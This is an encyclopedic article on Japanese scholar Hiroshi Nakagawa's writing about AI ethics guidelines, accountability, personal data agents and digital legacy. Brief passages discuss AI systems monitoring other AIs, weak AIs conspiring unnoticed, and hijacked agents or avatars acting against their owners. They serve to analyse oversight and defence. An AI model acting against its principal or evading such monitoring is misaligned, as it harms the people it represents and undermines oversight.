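# Hiroshi Nakagawa on AI ethics, privacy and responsibility

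## Nakagawa's career, writings and part in guideline work

Hiroshi Nakagawa (中川裕志) is a Japanese computer scientist who worked for decades on language processing and machine learning and then turned to privacy, AI ethics and law. He taught at the University of Tokyo until 2018 and afterwards led a team on AI and the legal system at RIKEN, a large public research institute in Japan. He writes, mostly in Japanese, about AI ethics guidelines (non-binding documents on how people should develop or use AI), the handling of personal data, software that acts on a person's behalf, and who pays when such software does harm.

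Nakagawa approaches these subjects as an engineer. He tends to ask how a legal idea would work as a system and which part nobody yet knows how to build. In much of his published work, he surveys other people's arguments at length and adds his own view in a sentence or a footnote, so it takes some care to tell the two apart.

### From Japanese text to personal data

Nakagawa earned his engineering degrees at the University of Tokyo, finishing his doctorate in 1980. He then taught at Yokohama National University, where he became a full professor in 1995. In August 1999 he returned to the University of Tokyo as a professor at its Information Technology Center, where he stayed until March 2018. These dates come from the university's notice on staff who retired that year, *平成 29年度退職教員の紹介*. It lists his fields as AI and privacy protection and names two textbooks, one on computer engineering (1984)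 and one on machine learning (2015).

His entry in KAKEN, the national database of research grants, *中川 裕志*, gives a clearer picture of his work in the years between. Its keywords include natural language processing, information retrieval, Japanese, term extraction (using a program to pick out the technical terms in a text) and privacy protection.

Nakagawa's team helped to run the PWS Cup, a contest in anonymising data, and won it once, according to Koiti Hasida's *社会における人工知能研究グループ研究成果* (橋田, 2026), a report on RIKEN's research into AI in society for a science ministry committee. Such a contest tests how well a method holds up when somebody tries to undo it. Anonymising takes more than deleting names, since a birth date, a postcode and a shopping history can together point to one person.

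The RIKEN team belonged to the Center for Advanced Intelligence Project (RIKEN AIP), which the science ministry set up in 2016 as a base for AI research. Nakagawa joined as a group director in 2018 and then led the AI Utilization in Society and Legal System Team. RIKEN AIP describes the team's remit as privacy protection, explainability, accountability, trustworthiness and AI agents, and the related laws, chiefly Japan's personal information law and the European Union's data protection regulation (GDPR). Apart from Nakagawa, all thirteen members held visiting posts. In *AI Utilization in Society and Legal System Team*, Nakagawa (2025) reported two lines of work for fiscal 2024, one on the legal status of AI agents and one with the visiting scientist Mayu Terada on the social effects of generative AI, including how readily people accept it.

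Nakagawa no longer heads the team. RIKEN AIP's *Annual Report FY2024* records a "wrap-up symposium" in February 2025, though KAKEN still lists him as team director for fiscal 2025. In 2026 the centre reorganised into three groups, for mathematical, domain and physical intelligence, and RIKEN AIP's *RIKEN Center for Advanced Intelligence Project* (2026) does not list his team. The new structure includes several technical teams from the old society group, among them those for security and economic statistics. KAKEN's *Nakagawa Hiroshi* lists his 2026 post as 客員主管研究員, a senior visiting position at the centre.

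### The main writings

His books and papers on privacy, ethics and law fall within about ten years.

- 2016: *プライバシー保護入門* ("Introduction to Privacy Protection") is a textbook that treats privacy as a matter of both law and mathematics.
- September 2019: *裏側から視るAI* ("AI Seen from Behind") is a general book with the subtitle "Threat, History, Ethics".
- 2020: Nakagawa, in *AI 倫理指針の動向とパーソナル AI エージェント* ("Trends in AI Ethics Guidelines and the Personal AI Agent"), compares nine guidelines from 2017 to 2019 and argues that attention moved from distant superintelligence to problems of the present, then sketches software that would manage a person's data in life and after death.
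- 5 December 2025: a research note in the journal *情報ネットワークローレビュー* surveys the debate on whether an AI can have legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties.
- December 2025: a chapter on the same question appeared in the paperback *AIの倫理* ("The Ethics of AI"), from the publisher Kadokawa.

The details of the last two come from Nakagawa's fiscal 2025 poster in *AI Utilization in Society and Legal System Team*, which also lists a talk on trust to the Information Network Law Association. On the poster he argues that people already trust AI output about as much as they trust other people's, and that the strength of this trust will determine how far they let an AI act for them. By then, legal status had become his main concern. In September 2025 he told the newspaper Nikkei, for a feature on AI as boss and strategist, that discussing AI's legal status was becoming more important (RIKEN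 AIP, 2025).

*裏側から視るAI* has the widest scope of these works. In the 2020 paper, Nakagawa refers readers to its chapter 5 on fairness and to the book for the ethics of military AI. He writes that engineers know how to make an AI's decisions even-handed with respect to sex, race or age once somebody has decided which attributes count, but that corrections such as affirmative action easily produce discrimination in the other direction. He sounds resigned about military AI. He writes that states' interests conflict too openly in the arms talks for ethics to receive much attention, and that even if advanced countries banned AI weapons, they would still need a way to respond to terrorists who used them.

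*AI倫理とエージェント* (Nakagawa, 2019), a talk he gave three months after the book came out, gives some idea of how he saw the "threat" in its subtitle at the time. In what he called a detour, he discussed the danger from AI systems that look weak. His main example was the flash crash, a market collapse too fast for human traders to keep up with. Programs buy and sell shares in fractions of a second, and the world's financial centres all work in much the same way, so a single trigger can set off a chain reaction among programs that could do little damage alone. He complained that work on AI ethics tends to focus on whether a single AI behaves morally. He proposed using separate AI systems to monitor the trading programs, or the whole network, from outside and detect early when losses pass a permitted limit.

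Nakagawa's point about single systems is good, and it still holds now that people run AI agents in large teams. His remedy is weaker, because he adds that humans must be able to trust that the watching AI works properly but offers no test for it. This leaves his original problem in place for the watching AI. The flash crash also gives little support to his bolder suggestion that weak AIs with a common language might conspire without anyone noticing, since trading programs can bring down a market simply by reacting to each other's orders.

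*AI倫理* ("AI Ethics"), also from 2019, is by Toru Nishigaki and Shigeo Kawashima, but it is easy to mistake for one of Nakagawa's books. Kawashima was a visiting scientist in Nakagawa's RIKEN team, and the title differs by a single particle from that of the 2025 paperback that includes a chapter by Nakagawa.

### His part in the guidelines

Nakagawa helped to write at least one of the guidelines he later reviewed, and by RIKEN's account two.

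Nakagawa's part in *Ethically Aligned Design*, a set of recommendations from the IEEE, the international engineers' association, is better documented. The second draft, "version 2", came out in 2017, and the finished "first edition" in 2019. In a footnote to the 2020 paper, Nakagawa says that he took part in the committee behind the chapters on personal data. He gives much of the credit for them to its co-chair John Havens, who had worked out the content with the other co-chair. Hasida lists the document among the team's achievements with the words "wrote part". The two accounts are consistent. Nakagawa contributed to these chapters, and by his own account the leading ideas were other people's.

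The second case is the Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* (人間中心のAI社会原則) of March 2019, the Japanese government's general statement on AI and society. The only evidence is one line in Hasida's report, which credits the team with writing part of the principles. Hasida does not say which part, and the line does not prove that Nakagawa sat on the council that prepared them.

In the 2020 paper, Nakagawa calls the IEEE document far superior to the others on the misuse of AI, and says it is the only guideline with a concrete design for a software agent that guards personal data. He contributed to that document, and he discloses his committee work. He is more critical of the Cabinet Office principles, noting that they warn of deliberate misuse only once and never of mistaken use, and that they adopt the United Nations' development goals without breaking them down into measures,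 which the IEEE did. He was therefore not simply favouring his own work, but his ranking of the IEEE text still needs an independent assessment.

Nakagawa also gave talks to the communications ministry, speaking to the AI subcommittee of a study group on information and communications law. This subcommittee was separate from the Conference toward AI Network Society, through which the ministry issued its own guidelines for AI development in 2017 and AI use in 2019. The talk that mentioned the flash crash was his first to the subcommittee, on 19 December 2019. He spent most of it on the existing guidelines and on personal data.

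He returned in fiscal 2021 to talk about impersonation. Nakagawa's *CAのなりすまし* deals with the cybernetic avatar, a virtual or robotic stand-in through which a person acts at a distance. His colleague Ishii covered the legal points, while Nakagawa covered technology and trust. He explained that someone who hijacks the owner's phone can pass as the owner, and that people dealing with the avatar will struggle to notice. The platform could watch for unusual behaviour, or avatars could watch one another, as neighbours do in a village. But a legitimate user may also behave unusually or change their mind. He also discussed an avatar that acts against its owner's wishes. The owner can switch it off, but the law would still have to settle whether the owner can cancel a contract the avatar has already made with a third party.

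### Why Japan's guidelines do not bind

None of the guidelines in the 2020 paper has the force of law, and for Japan this was a deliberate choice. The reason, which Nakagawa reports as the dominant view, was that AI moves so fast that hard law would hold back its development. He cites discussions in the communications ministry's conference and the Cabinet Office group on the social principles, but does not argue for this view himself. He also warns that the word "guideline" can be misleading. When a Japanese ministry publishes a guideline to an existing statute, companies take it more or less as an instruction, but the AI guidelines were not tied to any statute.

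Nakagawa proposes putting AI ethics guidelines into effect through technical standards, above all international ones, because these reach developers in every country. He names the standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEEE's P7000 series, which builds on *Ethically Aligned Design*. Hasida's team at RIKEN has since taken this approach. Hasida describes its work on ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for the logs that AI systems keep. It is due to become a harmonised standard under the EU's AI Act, which means companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act.

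A second route is imitation by legislators. In his 2019 talk, Nakagawa pointed out that the privacy guidelines of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had no binding force in 1980 either, but became the baseline for privacy laws in many countries. This is a fair precedent, but the process was slow. Japan passed its general privacy law for businesses in 2003, twenty-three years later, while the case for soft law in AI rests on the speed of the technology.

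Japan now also has a light AI statute, the AI Act. One Asia Lawyers' *グローバルビジネスと人権* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, describes the Act and the guidelines that accompany it. The government promulgated the Act on 4 June 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. Only Article 7 of its 28 articles is in substance addressed to companies, and the Act contains no penalties. On 19 December 2025, the government's AI Strategy Headquarters adopted a guideline on the proper development and use of AI, based on Article 13. The separate AI Guidelines for Business, now in version 1.2 of 31 March 2026, are more detailed. *AI セーフティ ファクトシート 2025* (2026), an overview from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), still lists the 2019 social principles first among the principles and strategies.

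The reasoning that Nakagawa reported in 2020 therefore still applies now that Japan has a law. But the December guideline, unlike the earlier ones, is backed by a statute, which may make it more like the guidelines Japanese companies are used to obeying. One Asia Lawyers tells its clients not to treat the lack of penalties as permission to do nothing. The firm also regards the present system as transitional, because the second AI basic plan, which the Cabinet approved on 14 July 2026, commits the government to actively and continuously reviewing the rules, including the AI Act.

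## How he reads AI ethics guidelines, and what he means by accountability

Nakagawa's 2020 paper compares nine guidelines. Five come from bodies he worked with or spoke to: the two versions of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, the Cabinet Office's social principles, and the communications ministry's guidelines on AI development and AI use. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology, coordinated a sixth, the Asilomar AI Principles. The other three are the ethical guidelines of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* by an expert group of the European Commission, and the OECD's *Recommendation* on AI.

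He arranged the nine guidelines from oldest to newest and marked each against sixteen themes, from control of AI and human rights to military use and well-being. A circle means the guideline stresses the theme, and a triangle means it does so only in part. A separate table lists the addressees (名宛人) of each guideline, the people its drafters wanted to reach. In the English abstract of *Focuses of Recent AI Ethics Guidelines and Personal AI Agent* (2020), he explains that the order of publication should show how AI ethics changed, and that the addressees should show what each organisation intended.

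The table below combines the parts of his two tables that matter most for his argument. The dates confirm his ordering. They come mainly from the communications ministry's *AIガイドライン比較表*, which compares much the same documents.

| Guideline | Published | Control of AGI | Transparency and accountability | Trust | Addressees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar | early 2017 | yes | no | no | developers, policymakers |
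| JSAI | Feb 2017 | in part | no | no | developers, AI itself |
| Ministry, AI development | July 2017 | yes | yes | no | developers |
| IEEE, version 2 | Dec 2017 | yes | yes | no | mainly developers, also policymakers |
| IEEE, first edition | Mar 2019 | no | yes | yes | mainly developers, also policymakers |
| Cabinet Office | Mar 2019 | no | yes | yes | developers, users, policymakers |
| European Commission group | Apr 2019 | no | yes | yes | developers, policymakers |
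| OECD | May 2019 | no | yes | yes | policymakers |
| Ministry, AI use | Aug 2019 | no | yes | yes | developers, policymakers, consumers |

Nakagawa thinks the guidelines began with fear of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with intellectual abilities at least as broad as a human's. Books by Ray Kurzweil (2005) and Nick Bostrom (2014) had spread the idea that AI might come to threaten humanity, and ethics looked like a way to keep it under human control. On his account, people then saw that AGI was still a long way off, strongly doubted that superintelligence was possible at all, and turned to the problems of AI already in use. Control drops out of the table after 2017, while transparency, accountability and finally trust are added.

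His judgement of the distance to AGI is now out of date. By December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Concern about control has also returned. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. More than 106,000 people have signed it.

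### How well the pattern holds

The two IEEE documents are the best evidence for the shift, because the same organisation wrote both within about fifteen months. Nakagawa's December 2019 slides list the chapters of version 2, which include one on the safety of AGI and superintelligence and one on autonomous weapons. None of the eleven chapters in the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design, First Edition* is devoted to either subject.

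But Nakagawa contradicts himself here. In his section on control, he writes that the theme disappears after version 2. In his section on safety, he writes that both IEEE documents, including the first edition, treat safety as a question of whether AGI will be safe for humanity. The chapter list supports the first statement, although AGI could still come up in a chapter on another subject.

The table's earliest entries have a bigger problem. Nakagawa writes that the Asilomar principles did not deal with transparency or accountability and do not mention safety directly. But the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) include one headed "Safety" (number 6), two with "Transparency" in the heading (7 and 8) and one headed "Responsibility" (9). Under number 7, people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm, which is very close to what Nakagawa calls traceability.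 In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) complained at the time that principles 7 and 8 were much too narrow, because they covered only harm and judicial decisions. Only the last five of the 23 principles are under the heading "Longer-term Issues".

So transparency was there from the start, and the drafters later gave it more space and detail. That change is real, but smaller than it looks in the table, where a blank cell is followed by seven circles.

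Eight of the nine guidelines address developers and seven address policymakers. Nakagawa explains that developers want to advance the technology or make something that sells, so they will not necessarily welcome a list of what they may and should do. An organisation that wants its guideline to have an effect therefore has to get it into state policy. He is less careful about the ministry's guideline on AI use. He quotes its fairness principle, in which the ministry addresses service providers, business users and data providers, but his table lists the addressees as developers, policymakers and consumers.

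### Article 9

The entry "AI itself" in the list of addressees comes from Article 9, the last article of the JSAI guidelines (*倫理指針*, 2017). Under this article, an AI that is to become a member of society, or something like one, must be able to follow the guidelines just as JSAI members do. Articles 1 to 8 set out duties for those members, such as respecting privacy and making no false claims about their work.

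Nakagawa finds this peculiar. He reasons that an AI with a human sense of ethics would need human-level intelligence, so the article must presuppose AGI. He guesses that it was included because the society was writing at the same time as the Asilomar group, and adds in passing that it could be read as the society granting AI legal personhood. He also takes the word "controllability" in Article 5 as a precaution against AGI. That reading goes too far, because Article 5 asks members to keep safety, controllability and confidentiality in mind and to inform users properly, which would be sensible advice even for the maker of a factory robot.

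The society's ethics committee had explained Article 9 when it published the guidelines. Its chair, Matsuo (2017), calls the article "reflexive", meaning that the guidelines apply to the things people make under them, much like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He writes that many people in Japan can easily imagine an AI as a member of society because they grew up with the cartoon robots Astro Boy and Doraemon. The committee wanted readers to ask what membership means and what it would mean for an AI to comply.

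Nakagawa was therefore right that the drafters had a very humanlike AI in mind, but probably wrong about their mood. Matsuo mentions no threat, does not connect the article with Asilomar, and presents it as a way to start a discussion. The article also need not be addressed to AI, since its wording sets a condition for admission that humans would apply.

Taken literally, it would also give AI a duty of self-improvement, since under Article 8, members must work ceaselessly to improve their own abilities, and an AI would have to follow the guidelines "just as members do". This is odd because the Asilomar drafters, in principle 22, wanted strict safety and control measures on AI self-improvement that could get out of control.

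### Whether the guidelines agree

At the end of the paper, Nakagawa writes that the content of AI guidelines is approaching consensus, though he advises reading any new ones carefully. The communications ministry had reported this in nearly the same words in August 2019.

Hatakeyama and Oiso (2023), in *AI 原則の国際的な潮流と日本のAI 原則の特質*, tested this for the ministry's two guidelines. They cite Nakagawa's paper as earlier work on the trend over time. They used as their benchmark a 2020 report for the Council of Europe, which drew eleven themes from 116 documents and concluded that the agreement on values was only apparent. They then compared what the ministry had written under each theme with the report's points.

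The ministry's guidelines cover ten of the eleven themes, all but solidarity, and the two researchers judge that they cover the main points fairly well. Their content, however, differs from that of the documents in the European report. On preventing harm, those documents discuss cyberwar and military use, while the ministry discusses technical safety and proper use by customers. On sustainability, the ministry expects AI to help solve social problems but leaves out the energy it consumes. On fairness, some of the documents in the report call for a right to appeal and to redress, while the ministry gives consumers no such right and expects them to inform themselves. The ministry also has its own concern, that people will grow so fond of a pet robot that they tell it their secrets.

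The Council of Europe sample leans towards Western documents, as Hatakeyama and Oiso point out, so some of these gaps may reflect which guidelines it includes. Their main point still holds, and much of the evidence for it is in Nakagawa's own paper. He counts the phrase "human rights" 140 times in the IEEE's first edition, but his table gives it the same circle as a guideline that mentions them in passing. He observes that few of the many guidelines demanding fairness define it. The European Commission's group refers only to bias in results, the Cabinet Office refers to bias in data and algorithms, and the IEEE declines to settle on one definition. His table can show that the guidelines had come to agree on a list of topics, and his claim of consensus is justified only in that sense.

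### From explanation to trust

Many drafters loosely use three of the words in those circles: transparency, accountability and trust. Nakagawa tries to put them in order, and this is the most useful part of the comparison.

Nakagawa begins by distinguishing explainability from answerability (答責性). Explainability is an AI system's ability to explain what it did, and the explanation is worth little unless somebody can understand it. He uses answerability to mean identifying who must take responsibility for an accident. Lawyers sometimes use the Japanese word as a synonym for accountability, but he deliberately keeps to the narrower sense.

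Explainability and answerability are the core of transparency. Transparency also requires traceability, so that investigators can follow an accident back to its cause, and communication among the people involved. Accountability (アカウンタビリティ) combines transparency with a working scheme of compensation and redress, a duty to report harm and a plan for limiting further harm. It concerns what has already happened. Nakagawa reserves the English word "responsibility" for the assurance that a system will run safely in future.

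Both starting points have a hard problem. An operator may do everything correctly and still get a bad result, because the system is complex, opaque and able to learn. Blame then moves to the system's designer or to whoever made the designer's tools, and it may be technically impossible to say which. Insurers have to write policies despite this uncertainty. An explanation would help, but only a system's developers can understand a printout of its internal variables. Nakagawa reports that research on explaining AI from the inside had made poor progress, and that researchers had turned to building simple imitations of the system. One example is a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that a person can follow from input to result.

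An imitation of this kind explains the original only as far as the two agree. This limits its use after an accident, because accidents tend to come from unusual cases, where a simplified copy is most likely to be wrong. Nakagawa does not discuss this limitation. The steps in his chain also do not have to happen in order. An insurer can compensate a victim without anyone having explained the machine, as happens with many other accidents.

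Because of this chain, Nakagawa objects to how Japanese writers normally translate accountability, as 説明責任, literally "responsibility to explain". He says people use the word as if giving an explanation discharged the responsibility. A company president explains and bows, and the matter is considered closed, but accountability on Nakagawa's definition still requires somebody to pay. He had raised the point in a talk on 5 March 2019, *人工知能技術開発の現時点における倫理的問題の諸相* ("Ethical Problems in Present AI Development"), where he credited it to a Professor Oya and suggested "explaining who takes responsibility" as a better reading. He added compensation to his definition only in the 2020 paper.

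Some Japanese officials seem to have shared the unease. Nakagawa notes that the communications ministry avoids 説明責任 and spells the English word out phonetically, and that the Cabinet Office prints both. According to Hatakeyama and Oiso, a footnote in the ministry's guideline on AI use defines accountability as naming the person responsible, giving reasons and compensating where necessary, which is nearly Nakagawa's own definition. However, neither of the ministry's guidelines settles the hardest question, which is who bears responsibility at each stage.

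"Mistranslation" is a little strong, because it assumes the original has a settled meaning. The Council of Europe report found that guidelines around the world hardly ever define responsibility or accountability. Nakagawa's definition is better read as a proposal. It is a good one because it lets readers check whether a company has done anything beyond publishing an explanation.

Nakagawa brings in trust last, because accountability is too complicated for ordinary users. Only a specialist can master all its parts, he writes, so they settle for trying the system and trusting it for the time being. He uses "trust" (トラスト) to mean a readiness to rely on a system or its provider without understanding the inner workings. He insists that trust is a relation between two parties, whereas "trustworthy" describes a party that deserves it, and he complains that Japanese writers mix the two up.

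The IEEE's first edition lists conditions that lead from transparency to trust. The system should be explainable and unbiased, meet standards fixed in advance, work efficiently and give reproducible results, and the people behind it should be able to explain bad results and face penalties for them. Nakagawa agrees that a user would trust an operator who guaranteed all this, but says that in his own view most users care more about whether the operator is reliable. They will ask whether its systems have had accidents, whether it has kept its promises and whether it paid up when something went wrong.

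In the March 2019 talk, he had explained what such trust rests on. People accept the accumulated results of mathematics or medicine without checking them. They accept a doctor because she passed a state examination, which means they also trust the state that set it. Accidents still happen, so he considers insurance a necessary part of the basis of trust.

This is a plausible account of how people behave, though he offers no data on users to support it (the experiments on trust in AI advice came later). He also does not draw the consequence that a provider must still be accountable even if trust saves the user the work of understanding accountability. A user can judge a provider's record only if somebody has reported the accidents, and a duty to report harm is part of accountability. A record is also weaker evidence for AI than for medicine, because a provider can replace the model behind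 a product overnight and the new one has no history. Users may also trust too much. According to Hatakeyama and Oiso, the Council of Europe report raises the question of whether governments ought to encourage public trust in AI.

### The drone and the candidates for blame

The March 2019 talk contains Nakagawa's hardest case for answerability, an autonomous drone that attacks a non-combatant by mistake.

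He builds up to it through the ethics of killing in war. He starts from the view that soldiers may kill enemy soldiers because they face a comparable risk of death themselves. A pilot who steers a drone from far away does not face that risk, so the justification fails. Distance also makes it harder to tell fighters from civilians, especially when fighters dress as civilians. The military responds by constantly collecting faces and records of movement, and estimating from patterns in the data who is a combatant. The drone can then strike that person first. An autonomous drone makes the estimate itself and will sometimes be wrong.

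Nakagawa lists six candidates for responsibility:

1. the developers of the general AI tools, such as a programming language or a machine-learning package
2. the people or firm that combined these tools into the drone's AI system
3. the defence ministry or similar body that specified and ordered the weapon
4. the military leaders who decided to use it, or the unit that did
5. the government that set up and runs the armed forces
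6. the citizens who elected the government

He does not choose among them. His own chain helps a little, because traceability would show whether the error came from the software, the data or a threshold somebody set for how sure the drone must be before it fires. The people who wrote a general machine-learning package did not know it would end up in a weapon. The body that ordered the drone and the commanders who sent it out knew what it was for and could have demanded a lower error rate, so they are the strongest candidates for responsibility in most versions of the case. Blaming the voters seems absurd, but it makes more sense to say that they should pay. A state that compensates a victim's family does so with taxpayers' money, and in the 2020 paper Nakagawa describes responsibility after an accident as mainly a matter of who pays.

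Earlier in the same talk, Nakagawa includes the suppliers of training data among those who share responsibility for an AI system. The list of candidates for responsibility in the drone case omits them, although this drone kills based on an inference from data.

Drawing on version 2 of the IEEE document, Nakagawa says it is important to fix in advance which powers people may never delegate to AI, and he names war, the death penalty and other matters of human life. The 2020 paper, where he is summarising the IEEE, gives the narrower examples of deciding whether to start a war and whether to pass a death sentence. The broader list would rule out building a drone that picks out a person and fires, but a ban limited to the narrower examples would still allow it.

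Nakagawa does not press for the wider ban, because he considers military use of AI unavoidable. He argues that much of the technology is public, that any country can catch up, and that everything important is information, which can spread over the internet as nuclear weapons technology could not. Treaty talks deal with the use of AI weapons and leave their manufacture to each state. He calls it unrealistic for the IEEE to ask engineers for designs that terrorists or dictatorships could not misuse. He also says that an army that builds ethics into its robots is certain to lose to one that does not.

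That last claim is too strong. It assumes that restraint always reduces military strength, but a drone that wastes attacks on civilians is worse both militarily and morally, and armies already follow the laws of war against enemies who ignore them. His point about the spread of the technology is much better supported. The Japan Institute of International Affairs (2024), in *人工知能・無人機の開発・拡散がもたらす安全保障への影響*, describes how forces in Ukraine converted commercial drones for reconnaissance and attack at low cost and with good results, and counts the Houthis in Yemen among those who have shown what drones can do. It also reports that Israel is said to have largely automated target recognition and attacks in Gaza, which has raised the question of how far humans still take part in the decision.

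None of the Japanese guidelines in the 2020 comparison mentions AI weapons, which Nakagawa attributed to a Japanese habit of keeping quiet on military subjects. The defence ministry has since broken with that habit. AISI lists a ministry guideline on responsible AI in equipment research and development, which follows a basic policy of July 2024. Judging by its title, the guideline covers the people who specify and build a weapon but not the commanders who decide to use it.

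## The personal AI agent, privacy and data after death

Nakagawa expects most users to judge a provider by its record, but they still have to decide what data to give it. To help them, he proposes a personal AI agent, which is software that holds a person's data and conditions of use and deals with outside services for that person, the principal. The idea comes from the chapter on personal data in the IEEE's first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*. In the 2020 paper, Nakagawa develops it into a rough design, which he calls his own suggestion for applying the IEEE's guidance. He expects many people to need such an agent because he thinks the online world has become too complicated to handle without help.

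He developed the design further in PATH-AI, a Japanese-British research project on privacy, agency and trust that ran from January 2020 to March 2023. He led the Japanese side, and the British partners were the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Edinburgh. In the project's final report, *PATH－AI*, Nakagawa also confirms that he helped write the Cabinet Office's social principles and sat on the ministry conference behind the guideline on AI use. He was therefore involved in four of the nine guidelines he compared, counting both IEEE versions.

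### How the agent decides

The agent stores the personal data and a list of conditions under which outsiders may use them. A condition can cover the purpose, how long the recipient may use the data, and whether it may copy them or pass them to a third party. When a service asks for data, the agent compares the proposed use with these conditions. If the use meets them, the agent hands over the data and the person gets the service. If no condition covers the request, the agent asks the person and stores the answer as a new condition.

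Suppose an online pharmacy asks for a customer's address to deliver an order. One of her agent's conditions allows this, so the agent releases the address. The pharmacy then asks to pass her purchase records to a market research firm for a year. No condition covers market research, so the agent asks her. She agrees for shampoo and toothpaste, refuses for medicines, sets a six-month limit and forbids further copying. The agent adds these terms to its conditions and tells the pharmacy what they are. When a supermarket makes a similar request a month later, the agent can answer without asking her.

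That last step is the difficult one, because the agent has to judge whether a supermarket is enough like a pharmacy and whether vitamin pills count as medicine. If it interprets her answer too broadly, it will release data she never agreed to share, and if too narrowly, it will ask so often that she starts approving everything. Nakagawa leaves this judgement to AI without saying how cautious it should be. The agent also cannot check whether the research firm deletes the records after six months, so enforcing her conditions depends on the contract and the law.

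The gradual approach is Nakagawa's response to an earlier type of system, the Personal Data Ecosystem, which required people to write all their conditions at the start. He says the system does not seem to have spread much, and that the conditions looked too hard for anyone but an IT specialist to write. He cites no usage figures, but his impression is plausible, since few people can list in advance every use a company might think of.

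A new agent has almost no information to work from and could make serious mistakes. In *PATH-AI*, Nakagawa suggests that the company selling the agent collect conditions from consenting users, replace their names with codes, and offer the results to others as templates. Someone buying a first car could then see what data people with similar shopping habits gave the dealer. The company has to keep each user's records together to find similar people, and a long record can identify its owner even without a name. Splitting the records protects people better but makes the matching impossible.

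Nakagawa says the choice depends on how well the company governs itself and whether users can trust it. This is awkward for a privacy tool, because the company holds a central store of what people will reveal and to whom. The records also show only what earlier buyers accepted, which may be more than they wanted to give.

### From before birth to death

People have personal data for longer than they can manage them, so Nakagawa wants the agent to cover the whole period. Even a fetus has personal data, such as its DNA and its parents' names. Japanese families record a pregnancy and the child's early health in a mother-and-child handbook, and he imagines an electronic version with far more genetic data. Few parents could manage that alone, so the agent would help them, and the child would take over when old enough. He notes that parent and child may disagree about the handover, and that researchers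 need to study real cases before designing it. Even after the handover, the child cannot take back data the parents have already released, which is a good reason to keep early releases to a minimum.

Nakagawa distinguishes biological death from "informational death", when people can no longer manage their own data. In a fatal accident the two happen together. In a long illness informational death may come first, and in dementia it comes much earlier. The agent still has the conditions after informational death, so it can go on handling requests as before.

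This works for familiar requests, but for a new kind of request the design relies on asking the principal, who can no longer answer. Dementia also usually begins gradually, so a woman may be unable to judge a data-sharing contract but still know that she does not want her son to read her diary. Nakagawa advises people to write down in advance who should take over, and admits that how to make the transfer is an open problem.

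### The files that heirs need to read

Nakagawa did some of his work on dead people's data with Akiko Orita. She led a government-funded research project on redefining "death" in a networked society, and he was a co-investigator. In PATH-AI, she contributed her findings on the subject and he ran the surveys.

A digital legacy consists of the accounts, messages, files and digital assets that a person leaves at death. Some of it is worth money, such as cryptocurrency or a file of bank passwords. If somebody dies suddenly without a will, the heirs may not know which accounts exist, and Nakagawa says that banks will not disclose them to people who are only potential heirs. The heirs could search the dead person's files, but these probably contain private data about living people, whom privacy law in Japan and the EU protects, although it does not protect the dead. He argues that heirs who read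 these data break the law, even if the will allowed it. They are allowed to read files that contain no such data, but they cannot identify those files without reading them.

He overstates the legal part. Japan's personal information law mainly binds businesses and public bodies, and the EU's regulation exempts purely personal or household activity. A company that opens a dead customer's mailbox must consider both laws, but a daughter who reads the files on her late father's laptop at home usually does not. In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice gave a dead girl's parents access to her Facebook account and held that her correspondents' privacy did not prevent it. The moral problem remains, because they wrote to her and not to her parents.

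Nakagawa's remedy is to have the agent read the files so that no human needs to. It would do two jobs:

- It would find and list whatever has financial value.
- It would recognise private data about living people and delete them or block access.

He calls the second job a large technical problem, because the agent must understand each passage in context and check whether the person it mentions is still alive. Today's language models are much better at this than those of 2020. But the two jobs can conflict. For example, an email in which a friend admits that he still owes the dead man two million yen is both an asset and a living person's private data. The heirs also cannot check what the agent deleted without reading the material themselves, which the agent was meant to spare them.

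For an account with an outside company, the agent can follow any arrangements the dead person made with that company. If there are none, what happens to the account depends on the agent's conditions and the company's terms, and Nakagawa thinks a legally qualified third party will have to intervene. He also wants such a third party to certify that the agent's instructions are genuine. He leaves cases with no instructions at all to future law.

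Another obstacle is that an agent's authority to represent its principal ends when the principal dies. In *PATH-AI*, Nakagawa considers making the agent a trustee then, which would require the law to grant it some form of personhood. He also considers appointing a human trustee who uses the agent as a tool. The second option is much more practical because the heirs would have somebody to complain to, and the trustee could decide what to do about the friend's debt.

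### Trust, impersonation and takeover

In the 2022 paper, Nakagawa examines what an agent, its principal and the outsiders it deals with need to know about one another. He treats the agent and the cybernetic avatar as largely the same thing. Trust has to be mutual between principal and agent, and between agent and outsiders.

Nakagawa starts with identity checks. A person can log in to the agent with a fingerprint or a face under existing standards such as FIDO2. The agent has no body, so it needs something like an electronic signature instead, and it must register with an identity provider, a service that vouches for users to other sites. It also has to prove whom it represents, because outsiders will want to hold that person to the deals the agent makes.

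An identity check shows who somebody is, but not how they will behave. Nakagawa therefore wants agents to store a history of the contracts they have kept and disclose it on request. The other party would use AI to estimate from this history how likely the agent is to keep its next contract. A new agent has no history to assess, and even a long history gives only a probability.

Nakagawa distinguishes two kinds of attack. In impersonation, a stranger poses as the agent's principal to gain its acceptance. In a takeover, malicious software gains control of the agent. Either way, the agent may still pass every check that outsiders make. A hijacked agent can also act against its principal by recommending a dishonest seller, agreeing to an absurd price or altering incoming messages. The principal has no electronic means of checking the agent, and the same attack may have disabled any monitoring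 program on the same phone. Nakagawa therefore wants the developer to monitor agents from outside.

He acknowledges that monitoring every agent is expensive and that there are few recorded impersonations to train a detector on. Legal penalties would be cheaper, but they do little when nobody can trace the malware, so he wants insurance for the victims. He also mentions that monitoring may violate the principal's privacy. This objection deserves more weight than he gives it, because people would adopt the agent to control what companies learn about them, and a company would then watch everything the agent does.

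Death makes impersonation easier, since the principal will never notice it. In *PATH-AI*, Nakagawa suggests that an avatar alert its operator when nobody has used it for, say, three days. The operator would then try to reach the principal, followed by a relative the principal chose in advance.

### How agents in 2026 compare

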